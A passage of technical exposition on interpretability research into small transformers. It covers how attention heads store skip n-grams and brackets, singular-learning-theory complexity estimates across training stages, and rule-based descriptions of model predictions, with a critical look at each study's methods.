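In "They accused the minister of fraud", the token before "of" is "minister", but it could be any of thousands of nouns. If 1:4 uses this pattern in the simplest way, it attends from "minister" to "accused" and makes "of" more likely. Because the verb's object fills the gap, the head has to attend to "accused" from whatever noun comes last. Ideally, it would attend less to "accused" from "the", since "accused the of" is ungrammatical. Wang and colleagues don't report the QK table for 1:4, so we don't know whether it does.

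Some of the head's other patterns come from the layout of web pages and news articles. It predicts "said" or "says" after a quotation, a slash later in a web address that contains "://", and "@" after "email". Another pattern, "(@…) October", probably comes from tweets embedded in news articles, where the author's name and username appear before the date.

Head 1:1 provides an example with all three parts of a skip-trigram:

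more … th → an

The model's small vocabulary seems to split "than" into "th" and "an". "th" could also begin words such as "thumb" or "thorough", but an earlier "more" makes a comparison likely, so "an" becomes a much better guess. The destination is always "th", as it is always "in" for "keep … in → mind". The study doesn't treat predicting "an" as a bracket pattern, because "th" has already begun to close the comparison.

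Some of the skip n-grams that head 1:3 follows are in abbreviations. The head helps to predict the full stops in "N.A.S.A." and "D.C.", which recur while the letters between them vary. Skip n-grams are marginal in layer 0, at 3.2% for head 0:2 and 5.7% for head 0:6. These heads help to predict the words that follow closing parentheses and some kinds of quotation marks.

### How much the percentages depend on the method

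The list of skip n-grams is the weakest part of the procedure. Wang and colleagues compiled its phrasal verbs by looking through the affected positions, then used the list to classify those same positions, so it is unsurprising that the list fits 1:4 well. The list is also incomplete. They say they probably missed quite a few patterns, and their bracket category leaves out "if … then", "as … as" and "so … that", among others.

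If a skip n-gram is missing from the list, the position usually stays unmatched because the words in the gap vary. If the whole phrase happens to recur with the same filler, it counts as an ordinary n-gram. The n-gram figures may therefore include some skip n-grams, and a longer list would probably raise the skip n-gram figures.

The order of the tests also matters because each position gets only one label. A bracket pattern can't also count as a skip n-gram, and a repeated phrase that passes the induction test never reaches the list. The test for ordinary n-grams comes last, so it applies only to positions that are still unlabeled. If the skip n-gram test had come second and included brackets, the same model's main skip n-gram head would have been 1:5.

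Each head is also labeled by its largest category, even if that category covers a minority of its positions, which is why 0:7 is called a bracket head with 23.4%. Even the label for 1:4 isn't secure on these numbers alone. The tests left 24.7% of its positions unmatched, and if all of those were n-grams, its n-gram total would be 47.3%, more than its 43.6% for skip n-grams. The label for 1:1 is safer in this respect, because n-grams would still be its largest category if all of its unmatched positions (8.3%) were skip n-grams. Wang and colleagues say that almost all of the positions for every head have an explanation by the end of training, but for some heads this relies on manual inspection.

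A broader problem is that 1,000 positions are a tiny part of what a head does. If the 100,000 samples are full length, they contain about 102 million positions, so the procedure keeps about one in 100,000. If removing a head raised the average loss by 0.02 per token, and the loss at the top 1,000 positions by 5 each, those positions would account for only about 0.25% of the total increase. The rest could come from weaker forms of the same patterns or from something quite different, and we can't tell which from the percentages in the table.

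The selection also hides the head's mistakes, because it keeps only the positions where the head was most useful. If 1:4 wrongly promotes "from" after "prevent the", ablating the head would lower the loss there, so the position would be excluded. One could find unwanted combinations like "keep … in → bay" by looking instead at the positions where ablation lowers the loss most.

Overlap between heads can hide useful patterns too. Suppose "from" has a probability of 4.8% without two particular heads, and each head adds 3 to its logit. One head raises the probability to 50%, and both raise it to 95%. Removing either head increases the loss by only 0.64, but removing both increases it by 3.0. The position might not rank in the top 1,000 for either head, even though the model relies heavily on the pair. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat their classification with pairs of heads removed.

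When a layer 1 head is removed, other heads can compensate only through this kind of overlap, because the layer 1 heads run in parallel and there are no later heads for the removal to affect. Removing a layer 0 head also changes what the layer 1 heads read, which may make them do better or worse. A prediction that gets worse without 0:7 may therefore depend on it only indirectly.

Using the average as the replacement probably matters less. The team also tried setting each head's output to zero and replacing it with the head's output from another text. All three methods gave broadly similar curves for each head's effect during training, with head 1:3 as the main exception. Using output from another text separated the types of heads most clearly, but the differences were small, so the team kept mean ablation as the default. They compared average loss and didn't check whether the same 1,000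 positions would rank highest with each method.

### Two descriptions of head 1:4

The study's appendix contradicts itself about head 1:4. It first names 1:4 as the head primarily involved in skip n-grams, with 43.6% of its positions, but a few paragraphs later lists it among six heads that are "almost entirely focused on n-grams".

The second statement can't be right if the first one is, because 43.6% leaves at most 56.4% for everything else. In the bar chart, n-grams account for 22.6%. The same contradiction appears in both the October 2024 preprint by Wang and colleagues and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

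The 1:4 in the list of six is most likely a typing error for 1:2, which has 84.9% n-grams but is missing from the list. The appendix contains at least one other such error, labelling the abbreviation head 1:3 in a paragraph's heading and 0:3 in its text. Head 1:4 does handle some ordinary n-grams, including "Associated Press" and other phrases from news articles, so "mixed" describes it better than either extreme.

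### Do the same heads appear in other training runs?

Wang and colleagues trained three more models in the same way but with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the training texts. All four models developed the basic types of heads:

| Run | Previous-token | Current-token | Induction | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 | 11 |
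| Second | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 | 13 |
| Third | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 | 11 |

Heads with the same number can do different things in different training runs. Head 1:3 matches split constructions in the original model but performs induction in the fourth. This is expected, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable at the start of training. Every run still has at least one previous-token head, one current-token head and at least one induction head.

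The remaining heads all seem to be multigram heads, but the evidence is less direct, because it comes from how a measure of each head's complexity changes during training. The appendix doesn't break down the heads in the new runs into brackets, skip n-grams and n-grams. So we know that multigram heads are the majority in all four models, but not whether each model has its own version of 1:4, or whether phrasal verbs are sometimes spread over several heads.

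Later work on these models hasn't settled this. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the same previous-token, current-token and induction heads for the original model, but it takes them from earlier work by Hoogland and co-workers, so the agreement isn't new evidence. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses a different method based on susceptibilities, which estimate how a part of the model responds to a small change in the data, and reports that this method automatically identifies different roles for the heads, as well as the induction circuit. This is better evidence that the heads specialize, though it comes from the same architecture trained on part of the Pile.

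The published version of the 2025 study also includes a test on Pythia-70m, a public model with about 70 million parameters. The team looked for previous-token and induction heads in this model and found both, but didn't classify the other heads.

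## When in training do these heads form, and how do they work together?

The two-layer model from the previous section learns bigrams first, then common n-grams and skip n-grams, and finally induction. As training continues, some patterns shift from heads in layer 0 to heads in layer 1, and head 1:5 comes to rely on layer 0 when brackets are nested.

### Five stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided this model's 50,000 training steps into five stages. They tracked the local learning coefficient, a measure of the model's complexity, and placed a boundary wherever its curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's predictions and heads during each stage.

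| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in complexity | What develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | bigrams |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common n-grams, use of position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no major change found |

By step 900, the model's predictions were close to bigram statistics. Their average cross-entropy with the bigram frequencies of the training text was 0.3 above the lowest possible value, measured on the same scale as the losses in the table.

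In the second stage, the model began to use position. Hoogland and colleagues showed this by setting the model's learned position vectors to zero and measuring the loss again. Before step 900 this made almost no difference, but afterwards it made predictions worse. This is consistent with the model learning longer n-grams, which depend on token order.

The team also tested n-grams directly, using 1,000 common sequences for each length. They made these by splitting the entries in GPT-2's vocabulary into the model's smaller set of tokens, so the sequences are mostly words in pieces, such as "P", "y", "th", "on". For sequences of n tokens, the score is

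(loss on the nth token of ordinary text) / (loss on the last token of the common sequences).

If the two losses are 5 and 2.5, the score is 2. Both losses would fall if the model improved generally, so a rising score suggests that the model has learned these particular sequences. For sequences of three and four tokens, the score rose greatly during the second stage.

However, none of these sequences has a gap. Wang and colleagues describe the second stage as the time when the model learns skip n-grams, but the evidence for this is less direct. They compared the model's predictions during training with those of two other trained models, one with no attention layers and one with a single attention layer. The first comparison highlights the bigram stage, and the second highlights the n-gram stage. Since one-layer models store many skip-trigrams, the two-layer model probably learns some during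 the n-gram stage too. The clearest example is "more … th → an", which already depended on head 0:7 at step 8,500. This pattern had therefore formed by the end of the third stage, but it is unclear whether it formed in the second.

The stages are fairly consistent between training runs. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four in all five of their runs, although the last stage split further in three of them. Wang and colleagues report that the third stage is missing from some of their four runs. This stage is probably the easiest to miss, because it is the shortest apart from the first and the change in complexity is small. The boundaries between stages also depend on how often one measures the model, how much one smooths the curve and how flat the curve must be to count as level.

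### The local learning coefficient

The complexity measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights make the same predictions. It describes how tightly the data constrain the weights. Imagine all the settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like

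ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. A low λ means that the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss much.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss rises as u² + v². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss rises only as u², then v can change freely and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If it rises as u⁴, the strip is wider and λ is ¼. When the loss is a simple sum of such terms, each quadratic direction adds ½, each fourth-power direction adds ¼ and each direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

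The coefficient λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting that is twice as close to the lowest loss, because halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. One would therefore expect a head that stores many unrelated phrases to have a higher coefficient than one that follows a single rule.

Nobody can calculate the volume for a model with 3 million weights, so the researchers estimate λ from a sample of nearby settings:

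λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss of the trained weights).

To get the sample, Wang and colleagues start from the trained weights and take many small training steps with random noise added. A pull towards the starting point keeps the weights from drifting too far. The multiplier nβ also controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low loss. They set it to 30 for most of their estimates. At that value, if the sampled weights have an average loss 0.5 higher than the trained weights, the estimate is 15.

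They refined the complexity measure in two ways. To measure one head's complexity, they change only that head's weights. To measure complexity on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, they calculate the loss on that text instead of the usual training text. Combining the two gives the complexity of one head on one dataset.

The theory behind these estimates assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training and hard to confirm at the end. Nobody knows the true values for a transformer, either. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the order of the heads more than the numbers.

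The estimate also depends on how steep the loss is, although the exact coefficient does not. For a loss that rises quadratically, a formula given by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, implies that a direction with curvature μ adds

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate, where γ is the strength of the pull. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the values Wang and colleagues used, a direction with a curvature of 6.7 adds about ¼ and one with a curvature of 0.67 adds only 0.045. In the exact coefficient, each would add ½. A head can therefore get a higher estimate because its weights have a steeper effect on the loss, even if the data constrain no more of them.

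### What the curves reveal about each head

Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient for each of the 16 heads throughout training. The curves are similar at first and then diverge, and heads of the same type tend to have curves of the same shape. The team ran clustering algorithms on the curves without using the labels from the ablation study, and the resulting groups largely matched those labels.

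In layer 1, the algorithms consistently separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four groups instead of two, the multigram heads split into three pairs: the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5, heads 1:1 and 1:2, and heads 1:0 and 1:4. Wang and colleagues found no obvious reason for the last two pairings. Head 1:4 has the highest share of skip n-grams apart from brackets, yet it was paired with 1:0, which handles mostly contiguous n-grams. So the curves can distinguish induction from memorized patterns and, to some extent, brackets from other phrases, but they don't separate skip n-grams from contiguous ones.

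The team chose the number of groups by eye, and standard clustering scores did not work well with only eight heads per layer. The groupings from the original run carried over to the three additional runs with a few exceptions. In the second run, for example, one grouping put a previous-token head with the current-token head.

Among the layer 1 multigram heads, those with more distinct patterns in their 1,000 most affected positions tend to end training with higher coefficients, as expected if the coefficient measures stored information. But the correlation is based on only six heads, and the counts include only patterns that the classification procedure recognized.

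The multigram heads in layer 1 have lower estimated coefficients on computer code than on ordinary training text, and the induction heads have higher ones. Code often repeats variable names and other sequences, which suits induction, while many of the phrases that multigram heads store are rare in code. The two induction heads have nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but on code 1:6 is clearly higher than 1:7. Ablation supports this difference, because the positions that depend most on 1:6 contain more punctuation and special characters.

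Some of the agreement might come from a flaw shared by all the estimates, so a check by a different method is useful. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output from another text, leaving the weights unchanged. The order of the heads by the resulting damage was very close to their order by the coefficient.

### Why some patterns need more than one layer

A simple skip-trigram needs only one head, but longer patterns can require heads in different layers. Take "not only … but → also". In

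He was not only late but

the next word is likely to be "also". It is much less likely after "He was only late but" or "He was not late but". The model should promote "also" only when "not" and "only" have both appeared.

If two separate heads in one layer respond to these words, their effects on the logit add up. Suppose the model should add 4 to the logit of "also" when both words are present, and nothing otherwise. If each head adds 2, the total is right when both words are present, but either word alone makes "also" about 7 times as likely relative to other tokens. If neither head adds anything, the total is zero even when both words are present. No pair of numbers works, although competition for attention within a head gives some extra flexibility.

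Two layers can solve this. A previous-token head in layer 0 adds a record of "not" to the position of "only". A head in layer 1 can then give "only" a high score when that record is present. With the same attention scores and OV entry as in the "Mr Quill" example, the logit of "also" rises by 3.9 after "but". In "He was only late but", the record is missing and the logit rises by less than 0.1.

Nested brackets are harder still, but one head can handle simple parentheses by attending more strongly to the closing bracket than to the opening one. Suppose "(" has an attention score of 8 and promotes ")", while ")" has a score of 12 and promotes nothing. After "(the train", the head attends to "(" and makes ")" more likely. After "(the train)", 98% of the attention goes to the closing bracket, so the head has little effect.

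The same rule fails in

(the train (a late one) had gone

because the inner ")" takes nearly all the attention even though the outer parenthesis is still open. If the OV entry for "(" is 3, the head adds only about 0.1 to the logit of ")". To do better, it needs information from an earlier layer about how the brackets match. This is only an illustration, and the real head 1:5 may use a different rule, but it shows how a head could manage simple brackets alone and still need help with nested ones.

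### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues propose that the multigram heads in both layers memorize simple patterns independently until about the end of the third stage of training. The multigram heads in layer 0 (0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 and 0:7) then lose some of those patterns, they suggest, and start supplying information to the multigram heads in layer 1, which take on more complex ones. The team calls this arrangement the multigram circuit.

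The idea partly came from an unusual estimate of complexity. The team compared the two-layer model's predictions with those of a trained one-layer model instead of with the actual next tokens in a text. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A one-layer model can handle simple skip-trigrams but cannot pass results from one head to another, so the estimate should mainly reflect how much each head stores about simple patterns.

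Early in training, these estimates were similar to the ordinary ones. They began to diverge around the third stage, falling for the layer 0 multigram heads and rising for the layer 1 heads. By the end of training, the layer 1 estimates had also started to fall, though less steeply. A fall was expected for heads that had taken on other functions, such as the previous-token heads, but surprising for the layer 0 multigram heads, because ablation showed that they mainly affect multigrams throughout training.

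One weakness of this evidence is that the method assumes the trained weights are at or near a minimum of whatever loss it uses. Once the two-layer model can do induction, there is no reason for its weights to minimize its distance from a one-layer model that can't. Some of the late changes could come from this mismatch rather than from simple patterns disappearing.

K-composition scores, which measure how strongly a later head's keys read from an earlier head's output, also suggest that multigram heads work together. The scores between layer 0 and layer 1 multigram heads fell during the second stage and rose again during the fourth. Each layer 0 multigram head's scores with the different layer 1 multigram heads rose together. Over the same period, the scores between multigram heads and induction heads began to fall.

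A high score means that the later head can readily use the earlier one's output, but not that it does so on real text. The scores may also have risen together because a layer 0 head started writing in directions that all the layer 1 multigram heads already read from. That would raise every score even if no two heads cooperated on a particular pattern.

Path patching provides the most direct evidence, because it isolates the effect of one head on another. The team first mean-ablated the layer 0 multigram heads and saved the output of head 1:5. They then ran the intact model on the same text and replaced only the output of 1:5 with the saved version. The layer 0 heads could still affect the predictions directly and through the other layer 1 heads. Only their effect through 1:5 was missing, so any rise in the loss had to come from losing that effect.

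The researchers applied path patching at different points in training, using artificial sentences with simple or nested parentheses. With nested parentheses, it raised the loss on closing parentheses, starting at about the time the other measures suggested the layer 0 heads were changing roles. With simple parentheses, it raised the loss somewhat in the fourth stage but had little effect by the end of training.

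The simple parentheses are a control. If ablating five heads had just made the input to 1:5 meaningless, 1:5 should have failed on simple parentheses too. The results therefore suggest that, by the end of training, 1:5 uses something from layer 0 specifically for nesting. Wang and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language.

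The test doesn't show what that information is or which of the five heads supplies it. Head 0:7 is a plausible candidate, because ablating it at the end of training affects many of the same bracket patterns as ablating 1:5, but the path patching removed all five heads at once. The team used path patching only on 1:5, so the claim that the other layer 1 multigram heads belong to the circuit relies mostly on the K-composition scores. We also don't know whether 1:4 needs anything from layer 0 for phrases like "prevent … from".

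### Patterns that change heads

Wang and colleagues applied their classification procedure at step 8,500 and at the end of training to see which patterns a head had lost or gained. The clearest example of a skip n-gram that changed heads is "More … th → an", whose prediction depended on head 0:7 at step 8,500 but on head 1:1 by step 50,000.

Similarly, head 0:0 initially helped to predict "ago" in expressions such as "years ago" and "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 had taken over these expressions, though it showed no sign of involvement at step 8,500. Head 0:0 still helped only where "ago" finishes a longer word, as in "Santiago" and "archipelago".

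Other heads changed more completely. Before head 0:7 became mainly a bracket head, it helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald", "transient" and "transactions". By the end of training, none of these completions was among the 1,000 positions it affected most. The two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, also followed simple n-grams at first. Head 0:0 spent part of its training attending to single spaces spread over the earlier text, then largely stopped and became an ordinary multigram head. Wang and colleagues don't know what that early behaviour was for.

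Training adjusts all the heads at once, and the model comes to depend less on one head and more on another for the same prediction. No mechanism transfers the pattern between them. Since "more … th → an" is a simple skip-trigram, either layer could store it. A plausible but untested explanation is that the layer 0 heads become more useful for passing information to layer 1, while a layer 1 head can make the final prediction equally well.

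The two snapshots may also exaggerate the changes. If 0:7 develops a very strong effect on brackets, they can push older patterns out of its top 1,000 positions even if the head still supports those patterns. A pattern can also drop out because a second head has learned it. Measuring both heads' effects on the same phrases throughout training would show whether the first head had lost the pattern.

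### Susceptibilities

A newer method looks for types of heads without testing for particular patterns in advance. *Structural Inference* applies it to the same kind of two-layer model. The method measures a head's susceptibility, which describes how the head would respond if a certain token in a certain context became slightly more common in the data.

The calculation again uses a sample of nearby settings for one head's weights. For each setting, it records the overall loss on the training text and the loss on the chosen token. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between the overall loss and the token's loss relative to that overall loss, so it is strongly negative when changes that make the head worse overall also make the token less likely. If damaging 1:4 in this way usually made "from" less likely after "prevent the dam", the standardized value would be negative, and one would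 say 1:4 expresses that prediction. A positive value means the head suppresses the prediction.

The study measured susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. It put each layer's susceptibilities in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each head. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the columns vary together.

| Component | Variation explained, layer 0 | Variation explained, layer 1 | What it separates |
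|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | starts of words from ends of words, with all heads alike |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | the induction circuit from the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | roughly, the bracket heads from the others |

The second component separates the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the current-token head from all the multigram heads. Relative to the main trend, the induction circuit expresses repeated sequences and the multigram heads suppress them, while the reverse is true for the ends of words. The same division appeared in all four training runs studied, which supports the distinction between induction heads and multigram heads.

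The third component is less clear. The five heads on its positive side include the three bracket heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) and 1:4. The study suggests that some of 1:4's patterns, such as "://" followed later by "/", are a little like brackets. This fits the idea that brackets and other skip n-grams are related, but the component accounts for only 0.11% of the variation in layer 1. The study also labelled tokens by only six properties, such as being the end of a word, a repeated sequence or a closing bracket. None of the six covered skip n-grams in general, so the study couldn't show that 1:4 specializes in them.

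Susceptibilities had very little correlation with the loss increases from ablation. The new method therefore isn't just ablation in another form, which makes the agreement about types of heads more interesting. But we can't tell from a large susceptibility which predictions would fail without the head. The analysis also handles each layer separately, so it neither confirms nor rules out cooperation between the layers in the multigram circuit.

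### Bracket matching in a larger model

Researchers have since applied these methods to much larger models. According to Ji and colleagues, these include Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a 9-billion-parameter model that scores other models' answers. But nobody had independently worked out what each component of these larger models did, so there was nothing to check the estimates against.

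Ji and colleagues ran such a check on bracket matching in Pythia-1B, a public model with about one billion parameters. They first identified a five-stage bracket circuit by intervening on the model's components. They then compared the causal effect of each of the 128 heads and 16 MLP layers with the shape of the loss around its weights, at 154 points in training.

Pythia-1B learned bracket matching gradually and only partly. With four types of brackets, it predicted the right closing bracket at 59.5% of the positions where one came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there. It ranked the correct closing bracket above the other three at 86% of positions.

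When the loss around a component's weights became steeper between two points in training, removing that component also tended to do more damage, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjustments. But this was largely a trend that all components shared, so head curves that rise and fall together may reflect the whole model's development more than any particular head's role.

The check also revealed a problem with the usual way of sampling nearby weights. In Pythia-1B, the standard pull towards the trained weights let each weight move by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate depended almost entirely on the pull. Ji and colleagues avoided this by restricting their samples to settings that preserved the predictions. It is unclear whether the same problem affects the much smaller two-layer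 model, for which Wang and colleagues used a different pull.

Even with the restricted samples, the number of directions that the data constrain only partly tracked development. It followed changes in causal effect across the whole model, but not the growth of circuit components that had already formed. If the two-layer model has a similar gap, a head such as 1:5 could become more important for brackets while its complexity curve stayed flat.

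## How much of a trained model do skip n-gram rules describe?

The closest-fitting of several hundred simple rules matched a small transformer's top next-token prediction 78% of the time on children's stories. On Wikipedia the figure was 65%. These results are weak evidence of how the models work, because the closest rule is chosen after the model has made its prediction. Researchers have also extracted rules directly from the weights of GPT-2 small. A list of about 100 skip n-grams seems to describe many parts of its early heads fairly well, but such lists fail when the head attends to another word instead or when the number of occurrences matters.

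### Rules built from training counts

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, treats the trained model as a black box and compares its predictions with those of rules based on counts from its training text. Each rule uses at most the last seven tokens of the context, keeping some, dropping others and replacing others with a wildcard that matches any single token. As in an ordinary n-gram model, Nguyen estimates each next token's probability by dividing the number of times that token follows the resulting pattern in the training text by the number of times the pattern occurs.

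Here are three of the rules for the context "keep it in":

| Treatment of "it" | Pattern in the training text | Phrases that support "mind" |
|---|---|---|
| keep | keep it in | "keep it in mind" |
| drop | keep in | "keep in mind" |
| wildcard | keep * in | "keep it in mind", "keep that in mind" |

The three treatments loosely imitate attention. Keeping a token corresponds to attending to it, and dropping a token corresponds to ignoring it. A wildcard is for cases where the exact word doesn't matter, as when the same continuation fits both "the tired dog" and "the furry dog".

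A rule that drops a word skips it in the context but still looks up adjacent words in the training text. Only a rule with a wildcard looks up a skip n-gram, and the wildcard's gap has a fixed length. Combining dropped words with a wildcard can imitate a variable gap. For example, after "keep the earlier warning in", a rule can drop two of the middle words, replace the third with a wildcard and look up "keep * in". The phrase "keep it in mind" then counts as evidence, even though its gap is one word long instead of three. The source can be at most six tokens before the destination.

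For every prediction, Nguyen computes the probabilities from each rule and picks the rule whose probabilities are closest to the model's. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the model gives "mind" 0.6, "place" 0.2 and everything else 0.2, while a rule gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2. The rule and the model agree if they have the same most likely token, which here is "mind" for both.

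In the main experiment, Nguyen trained a model with 160 million parameters on 480 million tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The test covered about 22,000 tokens from 100 stories that the model had not seen. For Wikipedia, Nguyen trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 4.4 billion tokens and tested it on ten passages of 2,048 tokens each.

| Rules to choose from | Number of rules | Agreement, TinyStories | Agreement, Wikipedia |
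|---|---|---|---|
| Longest recent sequence that occurs in training | no choice | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Recent sequences of any length up to seven | 8 | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with dropped tokens allowed | 128 | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| The same, with wildcards too | 610 | 78.0% | 65.0% |

(The paper puts the last number of rules at 378. Its own way of counting gives 610, and 378 seems to leave out most of the rules that reach back fewer than seven tokens.)

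Allowing gaps raises agreement by about 12 points on both collections. The abstract gives slightly higher totals, 79% and 68%, which come from picking the rule whose largest difference from the model on any single token is smallest.

Longer contexts would probably raise agreement further. With all the rules available, agreement on TinyStories is 30.0% with one token of context, 62.4% with four and 78.0% with seven, and the seventh token adds four points. Model size affects agreement much less. When Nguyen trained models of 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters for one pass through TinyStories, their accuracy on the actual next token rose from 63.2% to 66.9%, but their agreement with the rules rose only from 77.9% to 78.2%.

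### Why agreement doesn't show that the model uses the rule

The rule that fits best can change from one token to the next, and the method doesn't predict which one it will be. Nguyen says the rules describe predictions without explaining them. Explaining them would require predicting when the model follows each rule.

The first two rows of the table show how much this hindsight can matter. Both use the same eight patterns, but in the first row a fixed procedure picks the longest one that occurs in the training text, while in the second the choice depends on the model's answer. That difference alone adds about nine points. Some of the increase may reflect how the model actually predicts, since it makes sense for a model to ignore a long context that occurred only twice in training. But going from eight rules to 610 also allows many more chance matches, so we can't attribute the whole 12-point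 gain to gaps.

A set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its own token with certainty, would always contain a rule that matches the model's top choice. Nguyen answers this objection with the distances between the rules' predictions and the model's. A rule that is certain of one token is at least 0.5 away from a model that gives two tokens equal probability, whereas the average distance of the chosen rules on TinyStories is 0.274. The average falls from 0.466 in the first row of the table to 0.381, 0.335 and 0.274 in the others.

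This excludes the extreme case. The fall itself is weaker evidence, because adding rules to a set can't make its best rule worse. With an average distance of 0.274, the model and the chosen rule still differ in where they put more than a quarter of the probability.

The 78% agreement is higher than the model's accuracy on the same kind of text, which is 69.6%. This is possible because the chosen rule often shares the model's mistakes. In one held-out story about a character named Roxy, the text continues "loved to climb", but the model and the closest rule both predict "play". A shared mistake is more interesting than a shared correct answer, though the match could still come from choosing the rule in hindsight. Some of the closest rules in the published examples depend on only one or two passages of training text.

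Even a perfect match between the rules and the model's predictions would not show how the model makes those predictions. For example, if "keep it in mind" has already appeared in a text, we can't tell from the counts whether induction or a stored skip-trigram makes "mind" more likely the second time. To find out, we would have to change the text or intervene in the model.

Proofs that a transformer can represent any n-gram model don't show that a trained transformer relies on n-gram statistics, as *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) points out. In that study's experiments, transformers learned n-gram models with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities less well than count-based methods did.

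The best evidence that the matches are more than luck comes from five models that Nguyen trained on the same stories in different orders. For about 6,000 seven-token contexts, Nguyen looked for one contiguous rule that fitted all five models on average. Where the models agreed closely, such a rule usually fitted well, even if the context was rare in training. This suggests that simple counts capture something stable about what these models learn, but it doesn't show which components produce the matching predictions.

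### Value scores and attention scores

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weights of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Multiplying out the QK and OV tables by token works only at the first layer, because the inputs to later heads no longer represent single tokens. The paper therefore uses features instead of tokens.

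The features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature, and the number that multiplies it is the feature's activation. Ideally a feature has a recognizable meaning, such as "the current token is *If*" or "this is a Canadian city". Researchers usually guess the meaning by reading the texts where the activation is highest. Friedman and colleagues object that this method is subjective and can't reveal what turns a feature off.

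The study used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the heads' input vectors, and trained a new autoencoder with 2,048 features for each head's output vectors. The aim is to describe, in terms of the input features, when an output feature will be active.

Let x_i be the vector at position i, and write it as

x_i ≈ sum over features k of f_k(x_i) d_k,

where d_k is the direction of feature k and f_k(x_i) is its activation. Before the final matrix W_O, the head's output at position t is the sum over i of A_ti W_V x_i, with A_ti as the attention weights. An output feature has a direction u for reading this vector. Its activation is the dot product of u with the output, or zero if that product is negative. Substituting the input features gives

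activation = max(0, sum over i and k of A_ti f_k(x_i) V(k)), where V(k) = u · (W_V d_k).

V(k) is the value score of feature k. If it is positive, attending to a position where k is active strengthens the output feature.

The attention scores break down in the same way. Before softmax, the score between positions t and i is

sum over features q and k of f_q(x_t) f_k(x_i) S(q, k), where S(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k).

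S(q, k) is the attention score between a query feature q at the destination and a key feature k at the source. If S(q, k) and V(k) are both high, the output feature should be active when q follows k, with any distance between them. This is a skip n-gram rule written in features:

[k] … [q] → output feature.

One of the clearest examples is feature 94 of head 0 in layer 0. Three of the texts where it is most active are

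- "If that's his attitude, then"
- "If a funeral home is not moving the body, then"
- "If you want to take the risk, then"

The weights alone suggest the same pattern. The key feature with the highest value score is "If", at 0.139. Its highest attention score is with "then", at 0.132, followed by "Then" at 0.089 and "you" at 0.088. So when the current token is "then", the head attends to "If" and the feature becomes active, which explains most of what the feature does.

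This rule differs from a skip-trigram in its output, which is a feature inside the model rather than a next token. "[If] … [then]" gives a source and a destination, but Friedman and colleagues don't work out which next tokens their output features promote, so we don't know how the pattern changes the next-token probabilities. They use "[Canadian city] … speaks → English" to illustrate the general idea, but that rule is not one of their measured results.

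### Choosing among 600 million pairs

With 24,576 input features, each head has about 604 million pairs of query and key features. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues first reduce these to 10,000 by taking the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then rank these pairs in one of two ways.

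The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores. "If" with "then" gets 0.139 × 0.132 ≈ 0.018, and "If" with "you" gets 0.012. This ranking can be computed without running the model on any text, but it can rank very rare pairs highly. The published list for feature 94 pairs the key "Both" with what appear to be features for positions 69 and 81. Those pairs could never match in the test because all the texts were 64 tokens long.

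The gradient-based ranking uses text to avoid this. It puts a multiplier of 1 in front of each pair's attention score and measures how much the output feature would change if the multiplier changed slightly. Averaging this effect over a small set of training examples gives the pair's importance. A pair that never occurs in those examples gets zero. One drawback is that a pair can look unimportant because it already works very well. When "If" already has 98% of the attention, raising its score slightly hardly changes its weight.

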